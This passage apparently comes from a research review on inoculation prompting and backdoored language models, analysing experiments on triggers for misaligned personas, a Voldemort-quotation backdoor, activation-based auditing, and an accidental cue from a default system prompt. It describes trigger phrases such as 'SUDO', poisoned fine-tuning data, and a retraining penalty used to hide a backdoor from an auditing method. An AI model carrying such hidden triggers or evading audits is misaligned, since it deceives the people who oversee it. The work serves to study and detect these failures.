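| GPT-4o | 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers | A request to answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat answers | A request to answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |
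| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code that users request for teaching | A classroom setting | Near 0% | 7.1% |

Fine-tuning on good data afterward left very little misalignment even with the Python request, so some remedies leave a much weaker trigger than others. The teaching-data result also depends on the model, since GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time in the classroom setting.

With the mixture of code and chat, putting a question inside a code template tended to raise the rate most, while adding a note that the user was a professional Python programmer raised it less. A broad gate would produce this graded effect.

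The recipe data included counterexamples, since every recipe without fish was safe. GPT-4o still extended the distinction well beyond recipes, to fishing trips and jobs in the maritime industry. GPT-4.1 had a trigger but also showed behavioral leakage, giving some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous. This leakage increased with the share of poisonous recipes.

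For inoculation prompting, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the malicious-assistant sentence. These copies gave misaligned answers after harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Neither the original model nor models fine-tuned on secure code did so.

This result counts against two of the rules considered earlier, "give harmful answers after this sentence" and "give harmful answers after anything that describes a villain". The gate might instead respond to something as general as a system prompt beginning with "You are a". The neutral-fact model in the medical-advice study seems to have a similarly broad gate, because new facts also trigger it. But the secure-code models were trained without an inoculation prompt. Training a model on secure code with the malicious sentence would test whether the effect requires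 insecure code.

### Prompts with the opposite meaning

Dubiński and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that match Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, together with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions included a request for the same unusual answer format, which became a cue for the persona. They trained another set of models the same way but with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The table shows how often the models called themselves Hitler when asked to give their name in the unusual format.

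| System prompt at testing | Models without inoculation | Inoculated models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | At most 1% in seven of ten models |
| The inoculation prompt | 0% | Nearly 100% |
| "When roleplaying, be funny!" | 69% | From 0% to 90%, depending on the model |

The contrast under the inoculation prompt is strong evidence of a learned rule, because the same words eliminated the persona in the models without inoculation. The joke prompt is weaker evidence, because it more than doubled the rate even in models that had never seen the inoculation prompt. Its effect on the inoculated models may therefore have little to do with any resemblance to that prompt.

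The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back at a substantial rate. The inoculated models' gate may detect the topic of unexpected characters without distinguishing instructions to adopt them from instructions not to, since an instruction and its negation share most of their words. The result would be surprising if the models were simply following instructions.

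The inoculated models differed only in their random seeds, yet some never adopted the persona after the joke prompt and others adopted it 90% of the time. The range of prompts that trigger the persona therefore depends partly on chance, and tests of one model may not predict how another model with the same training will behave.

The results also depend on the choice of inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues tried a second prompt, asking for answers that "a well-known 20th-century person" might have given to personal questions. Models called themselves Hitler in about 90% of answers with this prompt and in none without a system prompt. Deleting either "well-known" or "20th-century" eliminated the effect, but some rewordings that kept the whole meaning still triggered it. A much narrower range of prompts triggered the behavior than with the first inoculation prompt, and the trigger seemed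 to depend on meaning.

Some prompts that did not bring back the name still made misaligned answers to general questions more common. A test for the name alone would have classified those prompts as not triggering the policy, so the range of prompts that appear to trigger it depends on which behavior the experimenter measures.

The gate can also depend on how surprising the training answers are. In another experiment, models learned to give false answers to trivia questions under a prompt that requested them. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers, only the exact training prompt produced misaligned answers to general questions, at a rate of 11.6%. When it was trained on another model's answers, the rate under that prompt was 21.6%. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate rose from 0.2% with the least surprising answers to 8.7% with more surprising ones.

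These results fit the explaining-away account of inoculation, in which unsurprising answers leave less for training to change. But the source of the answers made almost no difference for Qwen3-32B in two comparisons, so a developer can't rely on training a model on its own answers to prevent a trigger.

### Similarity inside the model

A word-for-word comparison would not have identified all of these triggers. Kwon and colleagues tested whether a model's own activations predict them better. For their inoculated Qwen models, they recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins, and averaged it over all the training examples. They then measured how similar the activation was under each of many other system prompts:

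similarity = cos(activation under the test prompt, average activation in training)

They averaged this over a set of questions, then used a separate set to measure how often each prompt brought back the suppressed behavior. The behavior was giving harmful answers in one experiment and writing in capitals in another, where they had suppressed it with the prompt "You always capitalize your responses."

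The table gives the rank correlation between similarity and the rate of the behavior. A value of 1 would mean that ordering the prompts by similarity also orders them by the rate of the behavior. A separate model measures text similarity by comparing the meaning of each prompt with that of the inoculation prompt.

| Behavior | Model size | Activation similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
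| Harmful answers | 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Harmful answers | 14 billion | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capitals | 7 billion | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capitals | 14 billion | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Activation similarity was the better predictor in all four cases. The values for capitals were probably negative because the test included prompts that discouraged capitals. Those prompts resemble the inoculation prompt in wording and subject but are unlikely to produce capitals.

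Kwon and colleagues chose the layer where activation similarity had the highest correlation with the behavior. Choosing the best of many layers inflates the correlation if they used the same prompts to choose the layer and to report the result. A caption describes the prompts in the layer comparison as held out, which makes this less of a concern. However, text similarity had no comparable setting to adjust.

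A bigger problem for the capitals result is that the chosen layers are at or very near the end of each network, where the last token's activation largely determines the first word of the answer. If a model is about to write in capitals, its activation there should resemble those from training examples with answers in capitals. The correlations of 0.90 and 0.92 may therefore show little more than that the output is predictable just before it appears. The result for harmful answers is more informative because the chosen layers were 16 of 28 and 32 of 48.

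The correlations also use each prompt's total rate of harmful answers without subtracting the original model's rate. Correlating similarity with the increase over the original model's rate would show whether similarity predicts how many harmful answers training added.

Kwon and colleagues did not change any activations, and they say that their evidence is only correlational, so the similarity may predict harmful answers without reflecting anything that causes them. An experiment could test this by shifting the activations under a harmless prompt toward the training average and, as a control, shifting them by the same amount in a random direction. If harmful answers appeared only after the first shift, the similarity would reflect something that helps to cause them.

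If the relationship is causal, an uncued prompt is just another point on a scale of resemblance to the training context, and a small trace under that prompt could simply mean that the resemblance is slight. Measuring the trace under many prompts would show whether it rises with similarity, as it would if the gate were broad.

### Near misses with normal answers

Prompts just outside a trigger can have a strong internal effect even after training to respond to them normally. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found this with a method for auditing a suspect model:

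1. Train a clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on thousands of ordinary chat prompts.
2. Run both models on new prompts and measure how much their activations still differ.
3. Average the difference over a group of related prompts and compare it with the differences on benign prompts.

The score is the number of standard deviations above the benign average:

z = (group average − benign average) / benign standard deviation

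The clean model learns whatever the suspect does on ordinary prompts, so a shift that is the same on every input, such as a uniform leaked trait, should mostly disappear from the score. A high score therefore indicates something specific to that group of prompts.

In the main example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had learned to reply with a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user expressed an obsession with the series. Ordinary instructions made up 90% of the training data. The rest was split about evenly between triggered examples and *near misses*, which were prompts close to the trigger paired with normal answers.

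Two groups of test prompts met only part of the trigger condition. The first mentioned Harry Potter without expressing obsession, and the second expressed obsession with a different fictional series. They scored 6.09 and 5.01, far above the top-5% threshold of 1.645. Elsewhere, the paper gives scores of 6.06 and 6.16 for the first group, but only 2.74 and 3.01 for the second. Both groups are clearly unusual on any of these figures, though the second may be much less unusual if the lower scores are correct.

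The model very probably answered these prompts normally. Its false-positive rate, the share of non-trigger prompts that produced a Voldemort quotation, was 0.00. However, that rate is not specific to these two groups and would not reflect subtler changes, such as a darker tone.

### The boundary of the rule or a partly active trait

Haselhorst and colleagues think the score reflects the part of the model that checks for the trigger, and that the behavior appears only later, as the model writes. A near miss would then score highly because the model has to work out that the full condition is unmet. Alternatively, the tendency to quote Voldemort might be partly active but too weak to affect the answer. The score can't distinguish these possibilities because it measures only the distance between activations, not the direction of the difference.

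Three other results favor the first view. In one, a model expressed left-leaning policy views only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Prompts about education policy scored 3.14, and prompts from people claiming to be civil rights lawyers scored 3.01. Each group met roughly half of the condition. Claiming to be a lawyer has no obvious link to left-leaning policy views, so a check for official status explains the lawyers' score more naturally than a partly active trait does.

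The timing of the signal also suggests that it does not come from a partly active trait. Early in training, the Harry Potter model often produced quotations when it should not have. These errors disappeared as training continued, but the score for related prompts kept rising. A partly active trait should have weakened as the model learned to answer near misses normally. The evidence is not decisive, because the model could have kept the trait active and learned to suppress it, as in the masked case described earlier.

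The most direct evidence comes from Haselhorst and colleagues, who tried to hide the backdoor by retraining the model with a penalty for differing from a clean model on near misses. At the weakest penalty setting, the trigger's success rate fell from 100% to 43%, and the false-positive rate rose from 0% to 6%. The model apparently needed those differences to separate triggers from near misses. But the penalty may also have made training harder in general, and they tested it on only one backdoor.

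The subject of the training data could also explain the high scores. The suspect was trained on questions about Harry Potter and the clean model was not, so their activations might differ on that subject even if the suspect had learned no rule. Haselhorst and colleagues showed that the same prompts do not score highly for unrelated suspects, which rules out a problem with the prompts themselves but not an effect of training on the subject. They acknowledge this difficulty for another suspect, trained almost entirely on tasks that involve automated grading, but it applies here too. They did not include the control that would test for it, a model trained on the same Harry Potter prompts with only normal answers.

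Prompts that nearly match the cue do not always produce a clear signal. The table shows scores for new prompts built the same way as the training data.

| Trigger | Behavior | Score for triggers | Score for near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | Voldemort quotation | 204.26 | 3.69 |
| Federal employee asking about policy | Left-leaning views | 6.98 | 3.69 |
| Emotional distress | Romantic advances | 7.73 | 0.91 |
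| Openly racist message | Sexist reply | 10.38 | 0.47 |

For the last two backdoors, the average near miss was within the normal range. A model can therefore learn a conditional rule without its internal state changing much on prompts that nearly match the cue, at least as this method measures it.

The removal test described earlier would help settle what the difference on near misses represents. Removing the difference should make Voldemort quotations more common only if the model uses it to recognize that the condition is unmet. Comparing the direction of the difference on near misses with its direction on triggered prompts would also help, but the experimenter would first need to use the missing control to subtract the effect of the subject.

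### Training with counterexamples

In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) added the uncued examples that ordinary inoculation prompting lacks and measured how much the gate narrowed. They used six combinations of model and traits, each with one desired trait and one undesired trait. In one, the model was meant to learn to answer in French but not in capitals. Most training examples showed both traits, and 5% showed only the desired one.

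Their method, *stratified inoculation prompting*, adds the inoculation prompt only to the mixed examples. The clean examples get a variety of prompts that do not request the undesired trait, including neutral instructions, unrelated statements and negations of the inoculation prompt. Repeating the clean examples until they fill a quarter of the training run gives them more influence.

This reduced the undesired trait under unrelated prompts in all six combinations, compared with ordinary inoculation. On average, the improvement extended to kinds of prompts absent from training. The three models trained on harmful advice also gave fewer misaligned answers to general questions.

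The improvement comes partly from the contrast between prompts, not only from the clean data. A matched control used the same training examples and number of repetitions but put the inoculation prompt on every example, and it leaked more than the stratified version. Variety in the contrasting prompts also matters. Giving all the clean examples one standard prompt was less effective on average, and it increased leakage in a model learning a poetic style.

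The effect of mistakes in selecting the clean examples depended on the prompt. Leakage rose substantially when examples with the undesired trait appeared under ordinary prompts, as expected, since they teach the model to show the trait without the cue. Putting clean answers under the inoculation prompt did little harm and weakened the trigger. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced up to half of the mixed answers under that prompt with clean ones, the trait became less common there, roughly in proportion to the share replaced, while the average rate under other prompts stayed low. The strength of the trigger and the amount of leakage can therefore vary separately.

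They also trained models to show the undesired trait only if the inoculation prompt included a particular password, using counterexamples that contained wrong passwords. They then tested nine wrong passwords and three altered versions of the right one, and even the most effective of these produced much less of the trait than the correct password. This is good evidence that training on near misses can teach a model to apply a rule quite precisely.

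However, some leakage remained. Models trained with stratified inoculation still showed more of the undesired trait across unrelated prompts than models trained only on clean data. These results also cover only the models' answers, not their activations. The Harry Potter backdoor was trained with counterexamples and had no measured false positives, but prompts that nearly matched its trigger still produced unusual activations. Normal answers to near misses are therefore poor evidence that the internal trace is gone.

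Describing how a model should behave when the cue is absent may be less effective than demonstrating it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* trained models on documents stating that AI systems behave badly in quarantine and normally elsewhere, then gave them harmful training. Prompts that resembled the quarantine cue still triggered bad behavior. The paper did not directly compare descriptions with demonstrations, so some other feature of the training could be the cause.

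### A claim of selective activation

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, trained models to adopt an evil, flattering or fact-inventing persona after a trigger such as "persona: evil" or "SUDO". The training data for each persona contained 500 triggered examples and 500 counterexamples, which asked the same questions without the trigger and had normal answers.

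Without the trigger, the models expressed the personas about as little as before training and refused 92% to 97% of malicious requests. Their scores for persona expression rose sharply when the trigger was present. Su and colleagues conclude that the trigger selectively activates a stored character and that training did not cause a global shift in behavior.

The behavioral part of this conclusion is well supported for the tested inputs, which either contained the trigger or lacked it. None were near misses, such as "persona: kind", a misspelled "SUDO" or a sentence that mentions evil, so the results fit both a model that responds only to the exact trigger and one that responds to a fairly broad range of similar prompts. Half of the training examples also explicitly taught normal behavior without the trigger, so the result provides little evidence about inoculated models.

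The internal evidence is that the activations' projection onto an "evil" direction stayed near its baseline without the trigger and rose with it. But the activations were averaged over the answer, and the untriggered answers were normal, so the low projection may reflect only the text being written. Measuring at the end of the prompt, before the model starts its answer, would be a better test.

Supporting the claim that the trigger activates a stored character also requires testing the original model with triggers such as "persona: evil", because it might already follow them as instructions. A meaningless trigger such as "SUDO" avoids this problem. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their internal evidence is correlational. It shows that the persona direction becomes active when evil answers appear, but not that a complete character was stored in the model beforehand. Training could instead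 have linked the trigger to a persona that the original model already had.

### A cue that nobody chose

All of these tests depend on the experimenter knowing which inputs contain a cue. Experimenters can easily be wrong about this, as an experiment from August 2026 shows. To create a harmless control, a researcher fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. The examples had no system prompt, so each received Qwen's default: "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant."

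The researcher later tested the model with and without the first of those two sentences, using 26 questions.

| Model | With "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud." | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% misaligned answers | 0% |
| Fine-tuned, first run | 4.99% | 2.08% |
| Fine-tuned, second run | 5.20% | 1.05% |
| Fine-tuned, third run | 5.36% | 1.68% |

The supposedly neutral default sentence had become a cue. The effect appeared in all three runs but not in the original model, so fine-tuning must have created the connection. Fine-tuning also made the control model somewhat misaligned even without the cue.

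The effect is small and its cause is unclear. Some of the conversations contained mildly harmful answers, and fine-tuning may also have weakened the model's earlier safety training. The sentence also made the first model's answers less coherent, and the standard score excludes incoherent answers. Counting every answer narrows the gap in that run to 3.5% versus 1.9%. Nearly all the effect came from 18 advice questions the researcher wrote. On the eight standard questions, the average difference was 0.04 percentage points, so a conventional test would not have detected it.

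An accidental cue can also distort comparisons of internal traces. The correct-advice model in the medical-advice study probably had Qwen's default prompt in both training and testing, so its 61% trace may include the effect of that cue, which the inoculated models' traces would not. Testing all the models under a neutral prompt that none of them had seen in training would be a fairer comparison. Experimenters should also inspect the exact text that reaches the model, including anything the software adds, before describing an input as uncued.
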